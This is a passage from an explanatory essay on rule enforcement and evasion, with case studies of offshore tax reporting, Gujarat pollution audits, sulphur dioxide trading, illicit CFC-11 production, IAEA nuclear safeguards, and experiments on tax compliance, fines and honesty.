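For decades, people could also avoid third-party reporting by keeping their money abroad, because a Swiss bank, unlike a Danish one, didn't tell the Danish tax authority about its customers. Governments responded with the Common Reporting Standard, which the EU Tax Observatory's *From Tax Secrecy to Tax Transparency* (2026) dates to 2014. Under the standard, a bank finds out where each customer lives and reports the accounts of those who live abroad to its own government, which automatically sends the information to the customers' home countries. More than 100 countries and territories have begun sharing information this way since 2017, according to the Tax Observatory's *Offshore Wealth and Uneven Transparency* (2026).

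The estimate that the richest Scandinavians evaded about a quarter of their tax relies on data from before these exchanges. Much of the hidden money seems to have been exposed since then. The Tax Justice Network, a campaign group that had long proposed automatic exchange, cites research that found Denmark had used it to uncover two-thirds of its residents' hidden offshore wealth. Some owners brought their money home, and others began to declare it.

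Denmark may be unusually favourable. Its tax authority already matches third-party reports to nearly everyone's return, so it can easily add reports from abroad. A country would gain much less if it couldn't match the foreign data to its own taxpayers, or if its firms could ignore a notice, as Ecuador's can.

Worldwide estimates also suggest that offshore tax evasion has fallen a lot, though they are much less certain. In 2023 the EU Tax Observatory estimated that households held offshore financial wealth worth about 10 per cent of the world's annual output, the same share as ten years earlier. But its central estimate was that owners were evading tax on only about a quarter of this wealth, whereas most of it had gone undeclared before.

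The bank reports provide a check on this. The EU Tax Observatory's *Assessing the coverage of the automatic exchange of information under the CRS* uses data from 16 countries, which covered roughly 30 per cent of the amount reported worldwide for 2022. Banks in financial centres had reported at least 30 per cent less wealth than the Observatory had previously estimated that households held there. Either some wealth is missing from the reports or the earlier estimates were too high. For the countries with the most detailed data, estimates of the share of offshore wealth that the system covers range from 38 to 93 per cent, which is too wide a range to establish how well it works.

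By any of these estimates, a large sum remains untaxed. Mealha (2026), in *Untaxed wealth of the top 0.1% eclipses assets of the poorest half*, reports Oxfam's estimate that the world's richest 0.1 per cent hold $2.84 trillion in untaxed offshore accounts. The untaxed sum could be that large even after falling by two-thirds, so this figure doesn't show that automatic exchange failed.

Some of the money moved to places and assets that the standard doesn't cover. Elisa Casi, Christoph Spengel and Barbara Stage found in 2020 that the standard had reduced foreigners' deposits in offshore centres by about 11.5 per cent, while the United States, which doesn't take part in the standard, seemed to attract more. Its own law makes foreign banks report on American customers, but the Tax Observatory notes that some countries have no agreement requiring the United States to send information in return.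 Residents of those countries can keep an American account without their own government being told automatically.

Some owners also moved money into property, because the standard covers financial accounts but not houses. Jeanne Bomare and Ségal Le Guern Herry used records of foreign-owned property in Britain to estimate in 2022 that 24 to 27 per cent of the money that left tax havens because of the standard went into real estate. Other owners could buy citizenship or residence in a low-tax country and give the bank that address, or buy crypto-assets, which governments plan to add to the information exchanges from 2027.

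These substitutes are worse for the evader than the original account. When only a few havens shared information, moving money to another haven was easy. A house is slow to sell, and in many countries it appears in a public register. Some very rich people will accept those drawbacks, but someone with $200,000 in a Swiss account may decide that declaring it is easier. Bank secrecy protected evaders for most of the twentieth century, then weakened within a few years once most countries required banks to report. The gap between tax owed and tax paid can therefore shrink even after lasting for decades.

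### Auditors in Gujarat

An independent report helps only if the person who makes it has little to gain from a false one. An auditor whom the audited firm chooses and pays can benefit a lot from a false report, because a lenient auditor gets more work.

The Indian state of Gujarat had required its more polluting factories to hire such auditors since 1996. Each auditor visited three times a year, measured pollution and sent the results to the state's regulator. Factories reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, though a proper one cost around 40,000 at a typical textile factory. At that price, some auditors probably never took the measurements.

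In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a new audit system at 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat. About half, chosen at random, kept the old system. For the others, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random fifth of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, auditors whose readings were closest to the engineers' earned more.

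Engineers also repeated the auditors' readings at factories under the old system. Auditors had reported that 7 per cent of those factories exceeded the limit on particles from their boilers, but the engineers found that 59 per cent did. Most of the auditors' readings were just under the limit, low enough for a factory to pass but not so low as to look suspicious.

| Boiler particle readings between 75 and 100 per cent of the limit | Old system | New system |
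|---|---|---|
| According to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| According to the engineers' repeat readings | 19% | 14% |

Across all the pollutants Duflo and colleagues compared, auditors under the old system falsely reported about 29 per cent of readings as within the limit. The new system cut this by about 80 per cent, to roughly 5 per cent of readings. Some reported readings still clustered just below the particle limit, which shows that false reporting continued.

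Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported higher pollution at the factories where the researchers had assigned and paid them. Because these were the same firms, differences between firms in skill, equipment or honesty can't explain the result.

Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so they couldn't measure each one's effect separately. Some evidence suggests the accuracy bonus helped, because reported pollution jumped under the new system just as the bonus began but stayed flat under the old one. The changes probably also depended on one another. Without repeat readings, auditors could have kept the higher pay and still reported what they liked, and repeat readings would have had less effect if factories could still choose lenient auditors.

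More honest reports also led to cleaner factories. About six months after the last audits, a separate survey found that average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system. (A standard deviation measures how widely readings for each pollutant vary.) Most of the improvement was in water pollution, which fell by 0.30 standard deviations. The change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from zero. Part of the overall difference came from a few extremely dirty factories under the old system. Capping the highest 1 per cent of readings reduces the effect to 0.11 standard deviations, although Duflo and colleagues had good reasons to think those readings were real.

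The share of readings within the legal limits rose by less than three percentage points from 57 per cent, which could have been chance. The dirtiest factories made nearly all of the cuts in pollution, and the regulator's penalties may explain this. The regulator threatened closure or cut off a factory's electricity or water in under 10 per cent of cases when a reading was less than one and a half times the limit, but in more than 70 per cent when it was above ten times the limit. A factory that went from twelve times the limit to four times had avoided most of the risk of these penalties and had little reason to spend more on getting below the limit. Better measurement made factories respond to the penalties the regulator actually imposed, which were much weaker than the written rule.

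Duflo and colleagues put the cost at about $1,300 per factory and the benefit at about $7,300, but they describe these figures as far from definitive. The test also lasted only two years. Chinese cities influenced the private firms that ran their air monitors by giving them other contracts, and factories in Gujarat might have found a similar method with more time. Duflo and colleagues warn that the engineers who repeated the readings could start to collude with the auditors.

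Gujarat's regulator adopted random assignment of auditors in 2015, according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. It also set their fees in advance, according to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India*. In August 2025 India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) issued national rules for environmental audits that also require random assignment. But they let auditors accept assignments from a project's owner too, and leave the fees to later guidelines. If officials accept audits from auditors whom the owners chose and paid, the conflict of interest that Gujarat removed will return.

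## Limits on sulphur dioxide, ozone-depleting chemicals and nuclear material

Some limits have lasted much longer than Gujarat's two-year audit experiment. American power plants have had a limit on sulphur dioxide since 1995, chemical companies have worked under a treaty on ozone-depleting substances since 1989, and most governments have accepted nuclear inspections since the 1970s or 1980s. These plants, companies and governments have had skilled staff, money and decades to look for gaps in the rules.

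### Sulphur dioxide from American power plants

Burning coal releases sulphur dioxide, which causes acid rain and forms fine particles that damage the lungs. Congress created the Acid Rain Program in 1990 to reduce these emissions. The programme began with 110 of the dirtiest power plants in 1995 and expanded to nearly all sizeable fossil-fuel plants from 2000. According to the EPA, a plant must hold one tradable allowance for each ton it emits, and the programme caps the total number of allowances. A plant that can cut emissions cheaply sells its spare allowances to one that can't.

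Instruments in the smokestack measure sulphur dioxide continuously, and the plant sends the hourly results to the EPA. The operator owns the instruments and might be tempted to switch them off when pollution is high, as someone may have done with the air monitor in Jersey City. The rules remove most of the benefit by requiring the plant to replace missing readings with substitute figures. The longer the outage and the worse the instrument's record, the higher those figures go, up to the most the plant could possibly emit.

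A plant that ends the year short of allowances automatically owes a penalty, without the EPA having to win a court case. Congress set the penalty at $2,000 a ton in 1990 and linked it to inflation. The plant also has to give up an allowance from the following year for each missing ton. In the late 1990s an allowance typically cost about $150, so the penalty, ignoring inflation, was about 13 times what a plant saved by not buying one. By the evasion condition, cheating paid only if the chance of detection was below 7 per cent, compared with 57 per cent for American tax fraud.

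In most years every plant has held enough allowances, and in the others the shortfalls have been tiny. This record comes from the plants' own instruments, but satellite data support it. Vitali Fioletov and colleagues reported in 2011 that satellite readings of sulphur dioxide over the largest American coal plants had fallen by about 40 per cent between 2005–2007 and 2008–2010. The stack instruments showed a fall of 46 per cent, which is close for two such different methods.

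Continuous measurement doesn't guarantee this result. China also requires instruments in power plant stacks, and it tightened its sulphur dioxide limits in 2014. Valerie Karplus and colleagues found in 2018 that satellite data did not confirm the large cuts reported by plants facing the toughest new limits. The people who ran the instruments still had a reason to want low readings, as with China's automated air monitors.

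Complying was much cheaper than expected. Before the law passed, some forecasts of the allowance price exceeded $1,000. Curtis Carlson, Dallas Burtraw and colleagues estimated in 2000 that the programme would eventually cost about $1 billion a year, and that trading could save $700 million to $800 million a year compared with a uniform emission standard. Much of the saving came from cheaper rail freight and had little to do with the programme's design. Congress had deregulated the railways in 1980, and the lower freight prices let plants in the Midwest burn low-sulphur coal from Wyoming.

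Power plants in the programme emitted about 15.7 million tons in 1990 and 8.9 million in 2007, when they got below the final cap three years early. EPA's *2022 Progress Report At A Glance* (2024) puts 2022 emissions at 852,000 tons, 93 per cent below 1995. The programme did not cause all of this fall. Coal-fired generation fell from 1.93 billion megawatt-hours in 2010 to 0.91 billion in 2022, mainly because gas and renewables replaced it (EPA, 2025). Emissions in 2010 were about 5.2 million tons, so sulphur dioxide per megawatt-hour of coal power fell by about 65 per cent over those years, and the rest of the fall in emissions came from burning less coal.

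The market for allowances failed. After a court struck down one set of stricter EPA rules in 2008, the agency wrote others that limited trading between states. Plants had to cut emissions so deeply under the newer rules that hardly anyone needed the old allowances, and by 2012 they sold for less than a dollar. Perfect compliance since then is weak evidence that the limit works, because plants have had little reason to exceed it, just as banks had little reason to exceed the cap on savings rates in 1955. The better evidence comes from 1995 to about 2008, when the limit was expensive to meet.

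### The treaty on ozone-depleting chemicals

Manufacturers once used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators, spray cans and insulating foam. CFCs damage the ozone layer, which blocks harmful ultraviolet light. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which every member of the United Nations has joined, rich countries stopped nearly all CFC production by 1996 and developing countries by 2010.

Several things helped the treaty. CFCs had millions of users but only a few dozen producers, so governments could limit production at a small number of factories instead of policing every refrigerator. The American company DuPont alone made about a quarter of the world's supply. Members also banned trade in CFCs with countries outside the treaty, so a country that stayed out lost suppliers and customers. Rich countries paid developing ones to change their equipment. DuPont had opposed controls but came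 to support them in 1986, as it developed substitutes it could sell at higher prices.

In the 1990s, smugglers brought thousands of tonnes of CFCs a year into the United States, because owners of older cars and cooling systems still wanted them and a tax had made legal supplies expensive. Demand shrank as the old equipment wore out, so the problem partly resolved itself.

A more serious breach came later, with CFC-11, a gas used mainly to make foam. In *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11*, Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2018) analysed air samples from remote sites around the world. Countries had reported almost no production since 2006, so the amount in the air should have kept falling at least as fast as before, but the decline slowed sharply after 2012. They used a simple model to estimate the extra emissions at 13,000 tonnes a year, plus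 or minus 5,000. Changes in how air moves through the upper atmosphere could have exaggerated the increase by up to half, but couldn't explain all of it. Nor could old foam, because its emissions should fall over time. They concluded that someone was probably making CFC-11 again.

Samples from remote sites could show that emissions had risen but not exactly where. In July 2018 the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, reported that 18 Chinese foam companies had told its investigators they used CFC-11. In 2019 Matthew Rigby, Sunyoung Park and colleagues reported that emissions from eastern China had risen by about 7,000 tonnes a year, mostly from around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. That was at least 40 to 60 per cent of the global increase. They had measured pulses of polluted air reaching stations in South Korea and Japan from nearby countries, and used a weather model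 to trace each pulse back to its likely source. No one has located the rest of the increase, partly because large areas of the world have no station close enough to detect it.

China inspected foam makers and shut down illegal production after the 2018 findings. Two papers in 2021 then reported that emissions had dropped.

| CFC-11 emissions, thousand tonnes a year | World | Eastern China |
|---|---|---|
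| Before the increase, up to 2012 | About 54 | About 6 |
| During the increase | 67 to 70 | About 13 |
| 2019 | About 52 | About 5 |

The world total remains high because foam and equipment made legally decades ago still leak.

If the illegal use began in 2012 or 2013 and had largely ended by 2019, stopping it took six to seven years. Detecting it took nearly all of that time, since emissions were back to their old level about a year after the 2018 paper appeared. Foam holds much of its gas for years, so production may have started somewhat earlier, in which case stopping it took longer.

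Extra emissions of 13,000 tonnes a year for six years come to about 78,000 tonnes, roughly what old products leak in a year and a half. More will leak from foam and equipment, which still held an additional 90,000 to 725,000 tonnes of CFC-11 according to the 2021 estimates. EFCTC, an industry body with an interest in playing down the problem, calculated that the new emissions were adding about 1 per cent to the chlorine in the upper atmosphere. The emissions do harm the ozone layer, but it can still recover if the cheating has stopped.

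The timing also suggests that producers returned to CFC-11 because its legal substitute had become scarcer and more expensive. Foam makers had switched to HCFC-141b, which damages ozone less, but China began to restrict that chemical in 2013. Production of CFC-11 no longer required a company like DuPont by then, because small workshops could make it from common industrial chemicals. The treaty had therefore partly lost the advantage it began with, when there were only a few dozen factories to watch.

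### How nuclear safeguards work

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, forbids most of its members from acquiring nuclear weapons. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that they don't divert material from power stations and research to bombs. These checks, known as safeguards, rely first on accounting. If a plant starts the year with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 50 kg and ships 60 kg, it should have 90 kg left. If inspectors measure 88 kg, the missing 2 kg may be a measurement error or a theft. Cameras, seals and unannounced visits help inspectors tell which.

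The system is built around how much material a bomb needs and how long it takes to make one. A "significant quantity" is roughly the amount from which a state might be able to build a bomb, allowing for waste. The quantities and conversion times in the table come from the IAEA's glossary. The detection goals come from *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* (Cochran, 2005) and apply to states where the agency hasn't ruled out secret activities.

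| Material | Significant quantity | Time to make metal bomb parts | Goal for detecting a diversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7 to 10 days | 1 month |
| The same, as pure chemical compounds | Same | 1 to 3 weeks | 1 month |
| The same, in used reactor fuel | Same | 1 to 3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3 to 12 months | 1 year |

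Thomas Cochran, a physicist at an American environmental group, thought these goals were far too slow. A state with plutonium metal could finish the parts for a bomb weeks before the monthly goal required detection. Even prompt detection would leave too little time for diplomacy. He also thought the significant quantities were about eight times too high for a skilled bomb maker.

His other criticism concerns measurement error in the plants that extract plutonium from used fuel. A pilot plant handling 80 tonnes of fuel a year extracts about 800 kg of plutonium, and its accounts are typically off by 0.5 to 1 per cent, or 4 to 8 kg, which is up to one significant quantity. In a plant ten times larger, the error is 40 to 80 kg a year, and a state could take 8 kg every month or two and hide the loss within that error. Accounting works well for countable items such as fuel rods, but much less well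 for large flows of liquid and powder.

### Failures in Iraq and North Korea

Iraq bypassed nuclear material accounting altogether. A British minister told Parliament that regular inspections before the 1991 Gulf War had indicated no significant diversion of nuclear material, but that Iraq had circumvented the safeguards (Hansard, 1991). After the war, inspectors discovered a very large uranium enrichment programme. The Middle East Policy Council's *How Saddam Almost Built His Bomb* describes many buildings constructed for research and development at Tuwaitha, a site inspectors had been visiting for years.

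The rules had confined inspectors to the buildings and material that Iraq declared. A former IAEA official, interviewed for a training series by PNNL, an American government laboratory, said that most of Tuwaitha's buildings were not under inspection. Inspectors came in April and November, and between visits Iraq could use even the inspected buildings for something else. According to CBRNE Central, inspectors also couldn't consider media reports, including some about Iraqi nuclear smuggling. Like the banks that used conduits, Iraq reported accurately, but much of its activity was in places its reports didn't cover.

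After invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq also planned to seize the safeguarded, highly enriched reactor fuel and make one bomb from it before inspectors could respond. Bombing in January 1991 stopped the attempt, and military force rather than the inspectors ended both programmes.

Governments then rewrote the rules, in steps that *Proactive or Reactive* (Mayhew, 2023) traces. In 1992 the IAEA's board confirmed that the agency could demand special inspections. In 1993 the agency's advisers recommended routine environmental sampling, in which inspectors wipe surfaces and analyse the dust for traces of nuclear work. In May 1997, six years after the discovery, the board approved the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors more information and access to more places so that they can look for activities a state hasn't declared. By then the gap had been open for about 15 years, counting from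 the early 1980s, when Iraq's secret enrichment work began. It is still open in countries that haven't accepted the protocol, which is voluntary.

The new detection methods had their first big success in North Korea. It let inspectors in under a safeguards agreement in 1992 and declared that it had separated plutonium once, in a small amount. Environmental samples proved that it had done more than it declared, but the IAEA could only report this to the United Nations Security Council. North Korea froze its plutonium programme under a 1994 deal with the United States, but the deal collapsed in 2002. North Korea then expelled the inspectors, announced in 2003 that it was leaving the treaty, and tested a bomb in 2006, 13 years after inspectors had caught it.

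The IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, said in April 2026 that there had been a "very serious increase" in North Korea's capacity to make weapons, and cited an estimate of a few dozen warheads, according to Euronews (2026). ExchangeMonitor's *IAEA* (2026) reports that in August the agency identified a second enrichment building at the Yongbyon nuclear site by comparing satellite images with photographs released by North Korean state media. Outsiders can still observe much of the programme, but this hasn't slowed it.

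### Safeguards in 2026

Most of the system runs routinely. IAEA (2025) counts more than 3,000 inspections at over 1,300 facilities in 2024, in 190 states. For 2025, according to a European Union statement, the agency concluded that all nuclear material in 75 states was in peaceful use. It was still evaluating another 63 states that had accepted the Additional Protocol. To reach the peaceful-use conclusion, the agency needs evidence that a state has no secret nuclear activities, and nobody looked for such activities in Iraq before 1991.

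Iran is the main exception. It stopped applying the Additional Protocol in February 2021, but inspectors kept visiting its declared enrichment plants. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) puts Iran's stock of uranium enriched up to 60 per cent at 440.9 kg on 13 June 2025. If all of it were enriched to 60 per cent, it would contain about 265 kg of uranium-235, or 10 to 11 significant quantities. Weapons usually use uranium enriched to about 90 per cent, but most of the work of reaching that level is done by 60 per cent.

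Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites that day, and the United States joined nine days later. The inspectors left, and Iran has not let them return to the bombed sites. The Associated Press's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) notes that the agency's guidelines call for checking such material every month. By November 2026 the agency had not checked it for 17 months. The only Iranian site it had inspected since June was the Bushehr power station, which runs on Russian fuel.

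Inspectors also don't know the location of an enrichment plant that Iran declared at Isfahan on 12 June 2025. They had planned to visit it the next day, when the bombing began. Early in 2026 they saw regular vehicle traffic in satellite images of the Isfahan tunnels where Iran had stored highly enriched uranium. They asked to inspect the tunnels, but Iran refused. After further American and Israeli attacks began on 28 February, Iran said inspections couldn't resume under the threat of more attacks. In June the IAEA's board passed a resolution, by 21 votes to three with ten abstentions, declaring that the agency could not verify that Iran had diverted nothing to weapons. When the board met in November, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*).

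Iran's case is hard to classify. Inspectors measured the stockpile as it grew, so it was no surprise, and they lost track of it because of a war. But the day before the first attack, the board had found Iran in breach of its obligations over undeclared material and activities at several other sites. Safeguards need a government's permission to operate, and a government can withdraw it when the information matters most.

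The worldwide record is better than these cases suggest. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but in 2026 only nine have them. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the treaty, and North Korea is the only country to have joined, left and built a bomb. Safeguards are only part of the explanation, since many governments relied on American protection or didn't want a bomb. South Africa secretly built several devices in the 1980s while outside the treaty, and chose to dismantle them before joining.

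### Why chokepoints help

Each of these limits applies at a place that the harmful activity has to pass through.

| | Sulphur dioxide | CFCs | Nuclear material |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chokepoint | A few thousand smokestacks | A few dozen producers, until small workshops could make CFC-11 | Highly enriched uranium or plutonium |
| Outside measurement | Satellites, as a check on stack instruments | Air samples, with few stations in some regions | Inspectors and samples, if the government lets them in; satellites |
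| Cost of complying | About $1 billion a year for the industry | Low where good substitutes existed | Giving up a weapon that some governments consider vital |
| Harm from one breach | Very small | Small and slow | Possibly hundreds of thousands of deaths |

Suppose an agent can reach a forbidden outcome by 100 independent routes, and the enforcer has a 99 per cent chance of blocking each one. The chance that at least one route is open is 1 − 0.99^100, or 63 per cent. If all 100 routes run through a single step, and the enforcer has the same 99 per cent chance of blocking that step, the chance falls to 1 per cent. Finding another 100 routes through the same step wouldn't help the agent. Blocking a chokepoint therefore addresses the problem of the nearest unblocked strategy, because the similar strategies all need the same step.

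An agent can still get round the chokepoint itself, and technology can make this easier. Early enrichment plants were huge and used enormous amounts of electricity. Cochran quotes the physicist Marvin Miller's estimate that a centrifuge plant making enough highly enriched uranium for about one bomb a year would need less than 100 kilowatts of power and about 500 square metres of floor, roughly two tennis courts. Governments also tried to control the supply of centrifuges, but the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea through companies in several countries. Every bomb still needs enriched uranium or plutonium, but it has become easier to enrich uranium in secret.

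Outside measurement can partly make up for a weaker chokepoint. Small workshops could make CFC-11 in secret, but much of the gas eventually reached the air, where it mixed around the world and stayed for about 50 years. A hidden centrifuge plant leaks very little, so similar global sampling would probably miss it. Nuclear inspectors also have less time. The six years it took to detect the CFC-11 were tolerable because the damage built up slowly, but the IAEA may have only weeks to prevent a single breach that could destroy a city.

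### Whether there was much to gain

These limits may have lasted only because few agents had much reason to break them. Power companies found cheap low-sulphur coal, chemical companies could sell substitutes, and most governments didn't want nuclear weapons. If so, a determined agent might have got past any of the limits.

Low stakes don't explain the sulphur dioxide record very well. In late 2005, when plants expected stricter rules, the price of an allowance reached about $1,600, while the penalty had risen with inflation to about $3,000 a ton. A plant that hid 10,000 tons would have saved $16 million, slightly more than Kisin and Manela's estimate of what an extra percentage point of required capital would have cost the average large bank in a year, and banks went to great lengths to avoid capital rules. Cheating on sulphur dioxide would have paid at any chance of detection below about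 35 per cent, yet there was no wave of violations. A high chance of detection is a better explanation for those years. Power companies also had cheaper options than fraud, since they could burn cleaner coal, install scrubbers or use allowances saved from earlier years.

The CFC-11 case gives the objection more support. Foam makers mostly complied while they had a cheap legal substitute, and some cheated once it became scarce. But the cheating stopped even though the substitute was no easier to get, because outsiders had discovered the cheating and the Chinese government acted. The people who wrote the rules also partly caused the low gain from cheating, by letting power plants trade emission allowances and paying developing countries to switch to substitutes. A regulator that makes the legal route cheaper reduces the reward for finding an illegal one, as Kane's example of joint production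 would predict.

For nuclear weapons, the objection is mostly right. Iraq and North Korea badly wanted a bomb, and safeguards stopped neither of them. Inspections made the work slower and more expensive, because both governments had to hide it or face sanctions. They delayed North Korea by more than a decade, which gave other governments time to act, but those governments never agreed on anything that outweighed the bomb's value to North Korea's leaders.

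## How much compliance comes from motive

Most governments that kept to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty never wanted a bomb, so their compliance is weak evidence that inspections work. Likewise, many people who pay their taxes or obey pollution limits might do so without enforcement. To find out how many would, researchers need a rule that nobody enforces and a way to see who follows it.

### A tax that nobody enforced

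Members of the Protestant church in part of Bavaria legally owe a local church tax of €5 to €100 a year, depending on their income. Each May the church sends them a letter asking them to work out what they owe and transfer the money. It could check their incomes against government tax records, but until 2012 it never had. In *Extrinsic and Intrinsic Motivations for Tax Compliance*, Dwenger, Kleven and colleagues (2014) matched the payments of 35,603 members to those records, so they could compare what each person paid with what they owed.

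Without enforcement, about 21 per cent paid at least what they owed, 6 per cent paid part of it, and about 73 per cent paid nothing. The tax supplied about 9 per cent of the parishes' revenue, and full payment could have raised that to as much as 33 per cent.

Most of those who paid probably did so because they thought they should, though some might have feared a check that was never going to happen. A letter ruling out checks hardly changed what people paid. More than half of the 21 per cent paid exactly the amount due. A wish to support the parish wouldn't lead so many people to the exact sum in the schedule, and Dwenger and colleagues conclude that many felt a duty to obey the law. These people used the written rule to decide how much to pay, so it mattered even without a penalty.

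In 2012 the church sent some randomly chosen members a letter announcing that it would check 10, 20 or 50 per cent of people's own assessments. Among those who had underpaid the year before, the letters raised the chance of a larger payment by almost 30 per cent, but cut the unpaid share of the tax by only about 3 per cent, for example from €94 to €91 of every €100 owed. The three probabilities had similar effects, so people may have reacted to the mention of checks rather than the number. A shorter, clearer letter that didn't mention checks reduced the unpaid share by about as much, so some of the non-payers must have been confused or inattentive rather than determined to evade. J-PAL's *The Role of Extrinsic and Intrinsic Motivations for Tax Compliance in Germany* reports that the church district later adopted a simplified letter.

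In another version, people were told that half of those who paid €10 or less would be checked, and nobody who paid more. Many people then paid just over €10, whatever they owed. This was the cheapest way to avoid a check, so even ordinary churchgoers dealing with small sums behaved as the premise about capable agents would predict.

People who already paid in full did not pay significantly less when the church threatened checks, so enforcement didn't noticeably weaken their sense of duty. The church also offered some members the chance of a reward, either a cash prize or public thanks in a newspaper. Those who had underpaid then paid less, while those who had given extra became more likely to increase their gifts. Dwenger and colleagues think the offers made the tax look voluntary.

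The 21 per cent figure doesn't carry over directly to other taxes. An income tax involves much more money, which makes evasion more tempting. But people could evade the church tax by ignoring a letter, whereas evading income tax usually means signing a false return, which may trouble more people's consciences.

### When a penalty makes conduct worse

Economists say that a penalty or reward crowds out a motive when it weakens a person's own reasons for behaving well. Suppose arriving late to collect a child is worth $12 to a mother, but the guilt feels as bad to her as losing $15, so she comes on time. A $10 fine gives her another reason to be punctual if the guilt remains. But if she starts to see the fine as the price of extra childcare, the guilt may disappear, and she will pay $10 for something worth $12. A $20 fine would bring her on time even without the guilt. If the centre abolishes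 the $10 fine and the guilt doesn't return, she will keep coming late.

In *A Fine is a Price*, Gneezy and Rustichini (2000) seem to have found a real case. They counted late pick-ups at ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel. After four weeks, six randomly chosen centres began fining parents 10 shekels (about $2.70) for each child collected more than ten minutes late. Twelve weeks later, those centres dropped the fine without explanation.

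| Average late pick-ups per centre per week | Six centres with the fine | Four centres without it |
|---|---|---|
| Before the fine (weeks 1–4) | 8.0 | 10.0 |
| During the fine (weeks 5–16) | 16.4 | 9.2 |
| After the fine (weeks 17–20) | 18.7 | 8.3 |

Lateness doubled and stayed high for the four weeks the researchers kept counting. The usual explanation is crowding out, but Gneezy and Rustichini give another that doesn't involve guilt. The contract didn't mention lateness, so for all parents knew, the centre might expel a child who was often picked up late. The fine gave them reason to believe that the worst outcome would cost about as much as half an hour of babysitting. Purely selfish parents would then come late more often, and they would continue after the fine ended because they still knew the centre was lenient.

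Gneezy and Rustichini couldn't rule out either explanation. The selfish one is a simpler account of why parents kept coming late after the fine ended, since the other requires that parents still saw the extra time as something for sale when it no longer had a price. If the selfish explanation is right, the centres had replaced a vague but frightening constraint with a clear but weak one, and the study isn't evidence about motives.

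The opposite happened in Asnières-sur-Seine, near Paris, which began to fine late parents in January 2013. Deschamps and Pénin (2014), in *La construction d'une sanction*, found that late pick-ups fell from about 159 a month to 96. The town had involved parents in designing the fine and had stressed the trouble lateness caused staff. The fine rose with the length of the delay and the parents' income. The town could also exclude a child in extreme cases, so parents couldn't treat the fine as the worst that might happen. Any of these features might explain the difference from Haifa, and a comparison of one year with the next can't separate their effects.

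In *Is a Fine Still a Price?*, Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues described the Haifa situation to people in online surveys. Respondents expected less lateness when there was a fine, and their moral attitudes to lateness didn't shift in the way Gneezy and Rustichini had suggested. But what people say in a survey may differ from what they do when work keeps them late.

The evidence from taxes is mixed too. Boyer, Dwenger and Rincke (2016) studied a German church levy and found that telling people about the legal norm crowded out the motivation of those who had little to begin with, but didn't affect strongly motivated people. Beer, Erard and colleagues (2025), in *Tax Audits and Their Effects on Tax Compliance*, found that face-to-face audits generally increase later compliance, while postal audits sometimes reduce it. People may resent a postal audit, or they may learn from it how little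 the tax authority can check. As in Haifa, compliance would fall in either case, so the fall alone can't distinguish a loss of goodwill from a loss of fear.

Crowding out probably happens, but mainly where penalties are small and motives are already weak. That gives regulators a reason to avoid token fines, but not a good reason to avoid enforcement altogether, because the Bavarian results suggest that people with a firm sense of duty mostly ignore enforcement.

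Governments can also appeal to motives directly. *Nudging for Tax Compliance* (Antinyan and Asatryan, 2024) combined the results of many experiments with messages to taxpayers. From a baseline of about a quarter of people complying, a simple reminder raised compliance by 2.7 percentage points, and an appeal to tax morale raised it by another 1.4. Doerrenberg, Pfrang and Schmitz (2024) found that moral appeals and threats of audit both increased payroll tax payments among small firms in a middle-income country. Announcing a high chance of audit brought in 50 per cent more extra revenue than the appeals did.

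### Bankers and coin tosses

Anyone who relies on motives also needs them to stay the same across settings. *Business culture and dishonesty in the banking industry* (Cohn, Fehr and Maréchal, 2014) reports an experiment with 128 employees of a large international bank. Each employee tossed a coin ten times in private and reported the results online. Every winning toss was worth about $20, but only if the employee's total at least matched that of a randomly chosen person from an earlier trial. Nobody could catch an individual liar, but honest people should win about half their tosses on average.

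Before tossing the coin, about half of the bank employees answered questions about their jobs, and the others answered questions about topics such as watching television. The television group reported winning 51.6 per cent of tosses, close enough to half to be chance. The group asked about work reported winning 58.2 per cent, from which Cohn and colleagues calculated that about 26 per cent of this group had cheated. Reminders of work had no significant effect on people from other industries, so Cohn and colleagues blamed the culture of banking.

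Collins (2022), in *Bankers are more honest than the rest of us*, notes that in the supplementary data, people from other industries reported 59.8 per cent winning tosses without any reminder of work, and students reported 57.9 per cent. The bankers who had been thinking about work behaved much like these groups, and the other bankers were unusually honest. But Collins doesn't believe that bankers are especially honest. He thinks the sample was too small and the result was noise.

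Rahwan, Yoeli and Fasolo (2019), in *Heterogeneity in banker culture and its influence on dishonesty*, repeated the experiment with six times as many bankers (768) in the Asia-Pacific region and the Middle East. They found no significant difference between bankers who had been thinking about work and those who hadn't. In the Asia-Pacific sample, both groups claimed more wins than honest reporting would produce.

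The repeat study has its own weakness, because only two of the 27 financial institutions the researchers approached agreed to take part, both of them commercial banks, according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Bankers Are Better Than Their Reputation* (2019). Cohn and colleagues replied that banks with a history of misconduct were more likely to refuse, and that the bank in their own study also did trading and investment banking. They may be right about that bank. But they had already cautioned, in a summary from the University of Zurich (2014), that their study didn't show a dishonest culture in banking generally, and the larger repeat study gives no reason to think there is one.

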